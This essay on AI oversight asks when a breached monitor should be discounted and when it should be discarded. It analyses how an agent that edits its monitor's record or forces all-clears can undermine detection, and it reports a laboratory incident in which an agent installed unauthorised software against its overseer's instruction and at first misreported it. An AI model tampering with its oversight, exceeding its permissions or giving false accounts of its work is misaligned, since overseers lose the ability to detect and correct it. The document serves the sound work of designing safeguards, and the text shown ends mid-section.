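# When AI oversight partly fails: graceful degradation or invalidation after a breach

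## What does it mean for oversight of an AI system to fail in part?

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and being able to stop it. People do part of this work, and other AI models do much of the rest. Suppose a software company has its programs worked on by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a code editor. A second model, the monitor, reads a record of the agent's work and either raises an alarm or gives an all-clear. One Monday an engineer discovers that a wrong setting let the agent edit that record throughout the previous week. The monitor gave 400 all-clears and three alarms that week, and nobody yet knows whether the agent altered the record.

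The company has to decide how much to trust last week's reports, whether to keep using the monitor, and whether to let the agent keep working. It cannot make these decisions knowing only that its oversight partly failed.

One answer is graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance in proportion to what has failed but remains usable. On this view, the company should discount the week's reports, add some precautions and carry on. The rival answer is categorical invalidation, which holds that after certain breaches a component's reports should be given no weight, however small the breach appears when measured. Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of failure has happened, so it helps to name the kinds.

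### What oversight consists of

An oversight component is any part that watches, grades or can stop an AI system (the overseen system), such as a monitor model, a human reviewer, a log or a shutdown control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of human oversight that includes both monitoring a system and intervening in it. The broader definition fits the example better, because anyone who stopped the agent would have done so in response to the monitor's reports.

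OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how such components work together in practice. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators with more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is one reason a developer might be tempted to leave some work unmonitored.

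People can rely on a component's reports only if the component meets certain conditions, called its safety properties. One is coverage, the share of the overseen system's activity that reaches the component. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had incomplete coverage because it concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and did not extend to every run in which a model used tools. Another is sensitivity, which concerns how the component classifies the activity it receives. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful events it passes as clear, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and point out that auditing a log achieves nothing if the audit cannot establish what happened.

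An alarm must also come in time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes, so a run could continue for about an hour. That delay is short for a training run that lasts weeks, but an agent can delete a database in seconds.

Integrity means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the record or the monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it for nuclear security as the accuracy and completeness of information, so a log with true entries can still lack integrity if some entries are missing. Another component is the power to intervene, which Gaube and colleagues divide into enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

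The remaining property, independence, causes the most trouble, partly because one word covers two different things.

### Two meanings of independence

Two safeguards have *failure independence* when they do not tend to miss the same events. A monitor has *independence from the overseen* when the overseen system cannot influence the monitor's inputs, workings or reports, and when developers do not train the system against the monitor. The definition includes training because a developer who rewards a model for outputs that the monitor passes will get more of those outputs, possibly including harmful ones.

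Safeguards can have independence from the overseen without failure independence, and vice versa. Two copies of the same monitor on a locked server are out of the agent's reach, but they share every blind spot. A human reviewer and a keyword filter have quite different blind spots, but if both read files that the agent can edit, a single edit can mislead them both. The second case is worse because losing independence from the overseen can also destroy failure independence, even between safeguards that looked diverse on paper. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the resulting mistake a lack of "failure independence coverage", meaning that designers assumed parts would fail separately when in fact they failed from a common cause.

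Nuclear regulators have separate criteria for failures within a reactor's protection system and failures that spread to it from the control system. NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the design criteria for the protection system, the equipment that detects accident conditions and starts the response. Criterion 22 covers the redundant channels inside that system. It requires that the plant stay protected through natural events, maintenance and accident conditions, and it asks for channels that work on different principles where practical. Criterion 24 requires that a complete protection system remain if any single component fails in the control system, which runs the plant. The parallel with AI is limited because a broken control system can make the protection system fail too, but it does not adjust its behaviour to what the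 protection system measures, as an AI system might.

Some AI monitors start out less independent than a reactor's protection system. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts, relies on text written by the system it oversees. Requiring total independence would therefore rule out some monitors before any breach occurred. Anyone who thinks a breach invalidates oversight entirely has to say which loss of independence counts as the breach.

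### Lost capacity and lost trust

A company loses oversight capacity when half its reviewers are on holiday or its log server runs out of disk space. It checks less of the activity, but the remaining checks are as good as before. The company in the example has instead lost trust in its monitor, which ran at full capacity all week, because the agent may have shaped the reports. A monitor is *compromised* when people know or suspect a breach of its integrity or of its independence from the overseen system.

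Suppose a monitor reads everything and catches 90 of every 100 harmful events, and then a disk failure wipes out a quarter of the logs. If harmful events are spread evenly across the logs, the monitor should now catch about 68 in 100, which is worse but still a known rate that a company can plan around. If the agent's behaviour instead depends on which of its actions leave a log, all the harmful events could fall in the unlogged quarter, and the monitor would catch none, even though the same number of logs is missing.

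A partial failure of oversight can come from an accidental or a strategic fault. An accidental fault is unrelated to what the monitor is looking for, whereas a strategic one depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar line between nonmalicious and malicious faults, but they define a malicious fault as human-made and intended to cause harm, so an AI agent that edits its own record fits that category awkwardly. The company monitoring the agent doesn't need to settle what the agent intended. If the edits tend to remove what the monitor would have flagged, the all-clears are misleading, and training could produce that tendency without anyone having planned it.

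Whether a failure was accidental is a poor guide to how serious its consequences are. The wrong setting in the example was an ordinary human mistake, as accidental as a full disk, but the company could no longer trust the reports because of what the setting allowed the agent to do.

Lost capacity is also easier to notice. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A dead log server usually leaves a visible gap, while a carefully edited record looks like an unedited one.

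### How a safeguard can stop working

Engineers have a family of terms for what follows when a part fails:

- A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave the overseen system without serious harm, such as a paused training run.
- A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures do only minor harm.
- A *fail-silent* component gives no output when it fails, where another design might give a wrong one.
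- A *fail-closed* safeguard stops the activity it guards when the safeguard itself stops working.
- A *fail-open* safeguard lets that activity carry on.
- A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job after a part has failed, usually because a spare takes over.

Fail-safe and fail-closed are different, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate terms for the corresponding ideas. *Fail safe* means shutting down in a way that prevents damage, though the failure may still compromise security. *Fail secure*, the closest official term to fail-closed, means preserving the secure state, though the failure may still do damage. For example, if a safeguard halts an agent midway through moving a customer database, the agent may be secure but the database may be left broken. Criterion 23 of the nuclear guide allows for this problem by requiring a protection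 system that loses power or is disconnected to fail into a safe state or into one that the designers have shown to be acceptable on some other basis. NIST also defines a milder option, *fail soft*, which means ending selected non-essential functions when something fails and is close to graceful degradation.

When a fail-silent monitor is attached to a fail-open safeguard, a monitor failure lets the agent carry on, and staff may take the silence for an all-clear. Making the safeguard fail-closed solves this problem, but it doesn't help when a compromised monitor keeps reporting. In the example, the monitor's reports arrived on time every day, so no rule of the form "stop if the monitor stops" would have stopped the agent.

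### The two positions

The argument for graceful degradation starts from the fact that no safeguard is perfect. Avižienis and colleagues hold that properties such as safety and integrity apply in a relative, probabilistic sense, because faults are unavoidable. A breach therefore makes an already imperfect monitor less reliable, and the sensible response is to estimate how much and compensate, for instance with more human review or narrower permissions for the agent. Discarding the monitor would also mean discarding its alarms, and the three from the bad week are probably worth reading. A company that treats its oversight as invalid after every breach may end up watching its agents less, and it gives employees a reason not to report the next wrong setting.

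Defenders of categorical invalidation can accept all of this for lost capacity, since their claim is about lost trust. An all-clear is evidence of safety only if harmful behaviour would probably have set off an alarm, and once the overseen system can influence the report, nobody knows whether that still holds. The company may have measured a miss rate of 10% last spring, but it measured that rate on records the agent could not edit. Evidence that the breach was small doesn't help if it comes from the records the agent can now influence. On this view, the all-clears should carry no weight until someone has checked by other means.

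Both attitudes appear in the two definitions of dependability (roughly, how far people can rely on a system) that Avižienis and colleagues give. Their original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Most machinery that meets one definition also meets the other, because a long record of rare failures is what justifies the trust. A compromised monitor may meet only the second, because its failures may in fact be rare but the company no longer has grounds for believing so.

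### What a breach may invalidate

"Invalid" can apply to a past report, to the component that produced it, or to the overseen system's permission to run. An argument that holds for one of these may not hold for the others.

In nuclear security, the IAEA glossary defines an irregularity as an unusual condition that might result from the unauthorised removal of nuclear material, or that limits the operator's ability to conclude that no removal took place. Under the second half of that definition, the operator can no longer claim that nothing is missing, even if nobody has shown that something is. The company is in the same position with its 400 past all-clears. If it kept a second copy of the record where the agent could not reach it, it can run the monitor again on that copy and get new reports, but the old ones stay void even if the new ones agree with them.

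The monitor itself may be less damaged. If the agent could reach only the record, the monitor is unchanged, and correcting the setting restores its inputs. If the agent could also change the monitor's instructions or alarm threshold, the damage may persist after the agent loses access. If developers have trained a model against the monitor, the effects are even harder to undo because the model carries them wherever it runs.

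Permission to run an AI system depends on more than its monitor. Developers increasingly justify it with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the case relied on a monitor that has failed, it has lost a premise, and whether the conclusion still holds depends on the other premises. An agent confined to an isolated test machine might reasonably continue to run, but one with access to customer accounts probably should not.

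In two decisions, OpenAI treated permission to use a model as a separate question. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, although nobody had tampered with a monitor. It restored limited access after it built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload which could resume.

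How much permission an agent should lose after a breach depends on how heavily the company relied on the monitor. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and say that the less provision one system makes for another's failures, the more it trusts that other system. A company whose only protection against its agent was the monitor therefore trusted the monitor completely, even if no one there had decided to.

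## When can a safety system lose a part and keep working safely?

The company in the example had only one monitor watching its agent, so it had no backup when that monitor developed a fault. Operators of reactors and airliners avoid this problem by using several safeguards for each important function, and they often continue operating when one is out of order. Defenders of graceful degradation can cite this practice and the arithmetic behind it.

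### What losing a layer costs

Suppose the company now watches its agent with three layers. A monitor model misses 10% of harmful events, a set of fixed rules misses 20%, and a human reviewer misses 5%. Each layer checks every action, and an alarm from any of them stops the agent. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a harmful event gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

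Then the reviewer resigns. The two remaining layers together miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of harmful events, twenty times as many as before. The company still catches 98%, and it can compensate by giving the agent less to do. Suppose the agent was doing 20,000 tasks a week and would have done something harmful in 20 of them. With three layers, about 0.02 harmful events a week got through, or one a year. With two, it would be 0.4 a week, or one every two and a half weeks. If the company cuts the agent's work to 1,000 tasks a week, it can expect one harmful event a week and a 2% chance of missing it, which brings the rate back to about one a year.

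This only works if cutting tasks reduces harmful events by the same proportion. A company that has to drop 95% of its agent's work will probably keep the most valuable 5%, and those tasks may well be the ones that need access to customer accounts.

How much a loss matters also depends on which layer fails. Losing a layer multiplies the number of misses by one divided by that layer's miss rate, so losing the rules would have led to five times as many misses, and losing the monitor to ten times as many. The company therefore has to cut back more when a better layer fails.

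The multiplication also assumes that each layer checks every event. In a chain such as OpenAI's, where small detectors pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, a harmful event escapes if either stage misses it. If the detectors miss 10% and the investigators wrongly clear 5% of what they receive, the chain misses 14.5%, which is worse than either stage alone. The chain saves money and reduces false alarms, but neither stage backs up the other.

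### Voting, and what to do with a broken channel

If any layer can stop the agent, every extra layer adds its own false alarms. Engineers often use voting to deal with this. In a two-out-of-three system, three channels watch for the same danger, and the system acts when at least two of them raise an alarm. In a reactor, for example, one faulty channel can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself.

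Suppose each channel misses 1% of dangerous events, independently of the others. The system misses an event when two or three channels miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose one channel breaks and the operators know it. They can treat the broken channel as a constant alarm, so that an alarm from either working channel triggers the system. The system then misses an event only if both working channels miss it, which happens 0.01% of the time. Alternatively, they can bypass the broken channel and require both working channels to agree. The system then misses an event if either working channel misses it, which happens 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the time.

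After the same hardware fault, one choice leaves the system three times better at catching danger than it was before, while the bypass leaves it 67 times worse. People might still choose the bypass because it causes fewer false alarms. The figures below assume that each channel also has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| State of the system | Dangerous events missed | Harmless events that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
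| All three channels working, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Broken channel counted as an alarm | 0.01% | 2% |
| Broken channel bypassed, both others must agree | 2% | 0.01% |

Bypassing a channel is dangerous when the system still requires two votes, as in the last row, though operators who want to keep a plant running and AI developers who want to keep an agent working will find that option tempting. The NRC's standard specifications generally require reactor operators to put a failed channel of this kind into the alarm state within a set number of hours. Operators who bypass the channel instead get the same 0.01% miss rate if they also let either remaining channel trigger the system.

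A channel can also get stuck on all-clear without anyone noticing. Because it never votes for an alarm, the system raises one only when both other channels vote for it, and so misses 2% of dangerous events. That is the worst row of the table, but the operators still believe their system matches the top row.

### Running with a part out of service

US reactors operate under technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence and list the equipment that must work in each operating state. Emergency cooling usually comes in two trains, each a set of pumps and valves that can do the whole job alone. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, an operator who loses one train must restore it within 72 hours or take the reactor out of power operation within another 6 hours. If the remaining equipment can't deliver the full flow of one train, the 72 hours don't apply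 and the operator must start preparing to shut down within an hour.

Engineers call the fixed period an allowed outage time. It limits how much risk an outage can add. In the three-layer example, three days at twenty times the normal risk add as much risk as 57 ordinary days, so one such outage a year raises the year's total by about 16%. If the company never replaced the reviewer, the year's total would be twenty times the normal level.

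The standard specifications also deal with the possibility that the remaining equipment has the same fault. When one emergency diesel generator fails, the operator has 24 hours to either establish that the other generator doesn't share the problem or start it and show that it works.

Airlines use minimum equipment lists, which specify what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and an airline's own list can be stricter but not more lenient. Most items have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days, and some come with restrictions. For example, an airliner with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order may have to fly lower. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. Engineers decide which faults are tolerable in advance, without the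 pressure of a scheduled departure, so pilots and mechanics don't have to decide at the gate.

### What makes it safe to carry on

These arrangements depend on four conditions: someone detects the fault, its size is known, the other layers still work, and there is a time limit on operating with the fault. All four are harder to meet with AI monitors than with pumps.

The most obvious problem is detecting that a part has failed. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about AI in British financial firms, argues that AI systems tend to degrade silently. A model whose accuracy is drifting still answers on time and in the right format, so a dashboard that only tracks whether it is running will show nothing wrong. Shelby recommends checking such models against test cases with known answers and deciding in advance what error level the firm will treat as failure. For the company's monitor,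 this could mean adding a few known harmful records to its queue every day. Without a threshold, staff who see the monitor miss two out of ten will be inclined to wait another day before acting.

A company can often plan for a fault without knowing its size. Suppose the reviewer stays but is exhausted, and nobody knows whether she now misses 10% of harmful events or 60%. The company can assume that she catches nothing and plan for the 2% that the other two layers miss. If the layers are independent, the true figure will be lower. Nuclear operators do something similar, because the specifications class a train as either operable or inoperable and don't count a pump that falls short of its required flow as partly working.

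The engineering practice that people cite for graceful degradation already includes a good deal of categorical invalidation, because it stops relying on the failed component entirely and lets the system as a whole degrade. The two positions conflict only if this is not enough, which can happen when a faulty part makes the other parts worse. For example, a reviewer who sees an all-clear from a broken monitor may read the record less carefully than she would have without it. If so, the broken monitor is worse than having no monitor, and the company has to remove its reports from her screen as well as from the safety calculation.

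The remaining layers must also be able to handle the extra work. If the monitor fails and the reviewer has to read four times as many records, she won't keep her 5% miss rate. According to Shelby, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" is not a control. A human fallback needs staff who can still do the job without the AI and who practise doing it. A company that laid off its reviewers because the monitor worked well can't count them as a layer, even if its procedures still list them.

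A paused agent is in some ways like a reactor that has been shut down, so a developer could fairly easily adopt a time limit like the 72-hour rule. The limit should be shorter when the remaining layers are weaker. The agent also has to actually stop when the limit expires, because extending the deadline every week would amount to accepting the risk permanently.

### When safeguards share a fault

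Everything so far has assumed that layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this assumption matters with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

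Engineers once hoped to get independence in software through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. The versions run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

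The researchers gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss it. Before accepting a program, the researchers required it to pass 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random cases and compared all 241 outputs for each case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

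Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. These shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in theory but goes wrong at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The students' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson judged that the specification didn't explain it either, since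 it had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their original paper concluded that voting systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but it did not claim that voting is useless.

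### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way nuclear engineers include shared faults in their calculations. It assumes that a fixed fraction, beta, of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects every channel at once, and that the rest are independent.

If beta is 10% in the earlier two-out-of-three system, each channel's 1% miss rate splits into 0.1% from the common cause and 0.9% from independent faults. The independent faults give the system a miss rate of about 3 × 0.009², or 0.024%. The common cause adds the full 0.1%, because voting can't help when all three channels are wrong. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate without shared faults.

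Adding more channels hardly helps, because even a hundred channels would still miss the 0.1% that comes from the common cause. With a beta of 10%, a redundant system's miss rate can be no lower than a tenth of a single channel's.

Shared faults also reduce what operators gain from handling a failed channel well. Without shared faults, counting the failed channel as an alarm cuts the miss rate by two thirds, but with them it only cuts the rate from 0.12% to 0.11%. Bypassing the channel and requiring both of the others to agree still raises the miss rate to about 1.9%, nearly as high as without shared faults.

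The model is crude because it assumes a fault affects either one channel or all of them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about 90% of the joint failures involved two, three or four programs out of 27. The risk of joint failure in a voting system built from three of those programs would depend on which three were chosen, but a single beta averages over those differences.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

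An AI developer who wants several monitors will probably build them from language models, perhaps from different companies. These models have learned from overlapping text with similar methods, so their mistakes are probably not independent. Several groups have measured how much the models' mistakes overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

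Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who picks the two most accurate models on the market as a monitor and its backup is therefore likely to get a pair that shares mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. The difficulty is that two accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. The older measure that Goel and colleagues build on subtracts this expected overlap from the observed one and divides by the most it could have been:

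similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar errors, again when comparing models from different developers.

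They also tested how this affects models that grade other models. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. Part of the reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it shares the misconception behind it. Developers who replace a model's self-assessment with grading by another company's model remove the model's bias toward its own answers, but may leave a weaker bias toward similar models.

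Both papers studied exam questions, and missing a harmful action in an agent's record is a different kind of mistake. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found correlations and didn't show that similarity caused the higher marks. I expect some overlap to carry over to monitoring, because a cleverly disguised action, like a tricky exam question, is hard for every model, but neither paper gives a number that a developer could use for beta.

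In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. On one million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Redundancy still helped, as a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three voting programs failed 131 times.

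That threefold improvement is far smaller than independence would have given. At the same failure rates, three independent programs would have failed together about 0.3 times on average. The improvement was also uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest, which happened to contain two programs with the same bug, failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average single program.

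Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a less extreme pattern on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure was less than 30%. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or changing the prompts.

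Voting can even make a system less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they outvoted the models that were right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

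A company that watches an agent is in a slightly better position, because a person can read the record when even one monitor out of 15 raises an alarm. This catches some problems that a majority vote would miss, though it also produces more false alarms. When the monitors are similar models, this is a reason to prefer investigating every alarm to taking a vote.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in the techniques that developers use to train models to behave well. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels shared almost all their weaknesses. These three fail together because they are all cheap and fit the way companies already build models. The analysis rests on judgement,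 not experiments, and deliberately leaves out monitoring. But its advice applies to monitoring too: a mediocre safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a better one that fails along with everything else.

### What shared faults do to the three layers

The company that lost its reviewer believed that its three layers together missed 0.1% of harmful events and that the remaining two miss 2%. But if the layers' misses overlap completely, every event the reviewer misses also gets past the monitor, and every event the monitor misses also gets past the rules. In that case, the three layers missed 5% all along, and the remaining two miss 10%.

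The loss now looks milder, because the risk has only doubled, whereas it would have risen twentyfold if the layers had been independent. A company that watched only the relative change might conclude that its oversight degrades gracefully, when in fact the extra layers had been reducing the risk very little. Cutting the agent's work to a twentieth would more than undo the loss, but the company would still face five times the risk it originally thought it had accepted.

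The company can measure the layers together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. It can stage harmful events, run them past all the layers and count how many get through, then repeat the test with each layer removed in turn. This gives it a miss rate for every degraded state. If 3,000 staged events produce no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for events like those is below 0.1%.

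Staged events can't confirm much lower rates. Confirming Dung and Mai's one in ten billion would take about 30 billion of them. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to let engineers take it for granted. Multiplying the layers' small miss rates together can't support a claim of near-perfect safety. A developer can defend a claim that its remaining layers miss about 2% of staged events, but only while the agent has no influence over the layers watching it.

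## Why might one breach of independence make a monitor worthless?

Staged events measure how often a monitor misses harm that the agent hasn't hidden, but after a breach of independence the company needs to know how often it misses harm that the agent was able to hide. The argument for categorical invalidation is that even a little hiding removes most of an all-clear's value, and that it is hard to find out afterwards how much the agent hid.

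### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose a company divides its agent's work into batches, 1% of which are harmful. Its monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. (The monitor in the running example raised only three alarms in 403 reports, so it must have a lower false-alarm rate, but these figures are easier to work with.)

Out of 10,000 batches, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of those and passes 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless batches and passes the other 9,405. That makes 9,415 all-clears, 10 of them wrong, so a batch with an all-clear has about a 0.11% chance of being harmful, roughly a ninth of the 1% chance before the monitor's report.

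Now suppose the agent can force an all-clear on half of the harmful batches, while the monitor works normally on everything else. The agent forces fifty harmful batches through, and the monitor misses five of the other fifty. Of the 9,460 batches that get an all-clear, 55 are harmful, or 0.58%. An all-clear still lowers the risk, but by less than half.

If the agent can force an all-clear every time, all 100 harmful batches pass and make up 1.05% of the cleared batches. This is slightly worse than having no report at all, because the monitor's false alarms still remove 495 harmless batches, but it no longer removes any harmful ones.

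| Harmful batches on which the agent can force an all-clear | Chance of harm after an all-clear | Chance of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.58% | 8% |
| All | 1.05% | 0% |

A small amount of control by the agent raises the miss rate sharply because the rate was low to begin with. When the agent controls one harmful batch in ten, the number of misses rises from 10 to 19, and the chance that a cleared batch is harmful nearly doubles.

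The same breach does more damage to a better monitor. With a miss rate of 1%, an all-clear would normally leave a risk of about 0.01%, and the same 10% control would raise that risk elevenfold. At 50% control, the better monitor leaves a risk of 0.53% and the ordinary one 0.58%, so the company gets almost no benefit from the better monitor's extra quality.

Adding a second monitor may not help either. If two honest monitors had the original rates and made independent mistakes, all-clears from both would lower the risk to about 0.01%. But if both read the same record, and there is an even chance that the agent controls that record completely, two all-clears leave a risk of 0.56%, barely lower than the 0.58% left by one. The shared record allows a common-cause failure that the agent can trigger when it matters.

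### Why alarms hold up better

Before the breach, 90 of the 585 alarms were correct, so a flagged batch had about a 15% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for an average batch. When the agent controls half of the harmful batches, 45 of 540 alarms are correct, or about 8%. Alarms become less reliable because an agent that hides harm removes correct alarms and leaves the false ones, but a flagged batch is still about eight times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

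Alarms are also easier to check. An alarm points to a particular batch, which a person can examine using evidence that the agent couldn't reach, and a false alarm wastes only the time this takes. To check the all-clears in the same way, the company would have to examine 9,460 batches, and it bought the monitor to avoid that work.

This gives the company a reason to stop relying on the all-clears after a breach but still follow up the alarms.

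The asymmetry has limits. Once an agent controls more than about 94% of the harmful batches, an alarm is evidence that the batch is harmless, and at full control every remaining alarm is false. The agent might also raise false alarms deliberately. If it controls half of the harmful batches and can get half of the harmless ones flagged too, only 45 of 4,995 alarms are correct, or 0.9%, and reviewers will probably give up long before they find them. But a ninefold jump in alarms is easier to notice than suppressed alarms, which leave no sign.

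### Why the size of a breach is hard to measure

If the company knew that its agent controlled no more than 10% of harmful batches, it could accept a risk of 0.20% and carry on. Defenders of graceful degradation would therefore measure the breach before deciding how to respond. But an agent with enough access to cause the breach may also have enough to hide its extent.

A manager who tracks the number of alarms could easily miss a total loss of detection. In a week with 1,000 batches, an honest monitor raises about 59 alarms on average. If the monitored agent suppresses every correct alarm, the monitor still raises about 50, because most of the alarms were false. Chance alone moves the weekly count by about seven in either direction, which can hide the drop.

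Counting the altered records can mislead too. Suppose the storage system shows that someone changed 2% of the records but doesn't show which. If the changes were random and hid any harm in the records affected, the miss rate would rise only from 10% to about 12%, and an all-clear would leave a risk of 0.13%. But only 1% of batches are harmful, so changes to 2% of the records could hide all of them. The risk after an all-clear would then be eight times as high, and the count of altered records is consistent with either case.

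A serious objection to treating every all-clear from a breached monitor as worthless is that unknown control isn't the same as full control. If there is a 10% chance that the agent can hide everything and a 90% chance that it can hide nothing, an all-clear leaves a risk of 0.20%, the same as if the agent controlled a tenth of the harmful batches.

The weak point is the 10% estimate. It has to be the chance that an agent with something to hide would have used its access, and an engineer who has watched agents do mostly harmless work has hardly any evidence about that. An agent that tampers with only one batch in a hundred could be tampering with every harmful batch. The same estimate also applies to all 400 of the week's all-clears, so if it is wrong, the errors don't average out.

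First estimates of a breach's extent can be too low even when nobody hides anything. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory in which an AI agent installed software after a second agent, assigned to oversee it, had told it not to. That instruction was the safeguard that failed, and no software enforced it. About 18 hours later, the overseeing agent found one unauthorised package in a routine review and removed it. A forensic review days after the incident found 107 more unauthorised directories and an overwritten registry that no longer listed any of the agent's 17 original tools.

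The overseeing agent missed most of the damage, even though it ran on another company's model, hadn't seen the article that preceded the installation, and read raw data instead of the first agent's summaries. The first agent's own account wouldn't have helped much, because that agent initially reported a technical failure and described a policy violation only when researchers questioned it in a structured way. This is a single case from a laboratory with loose controls, and Cuadros ran the system himself. But if an independent reviewer can underestimate the damage this badly, an estimate from a record that the agent could edit deserves even less trust.

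### Parts that may lie

Computer scientists have a formal model for this kind of failure. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers faulty parts that can send anything to anyone, including different messages to different recipients. Engineers now call such failures Byzantine faults. In simpler models, a faulty part stops working or gives everyone the same wrong value.

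In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if he is loyal.

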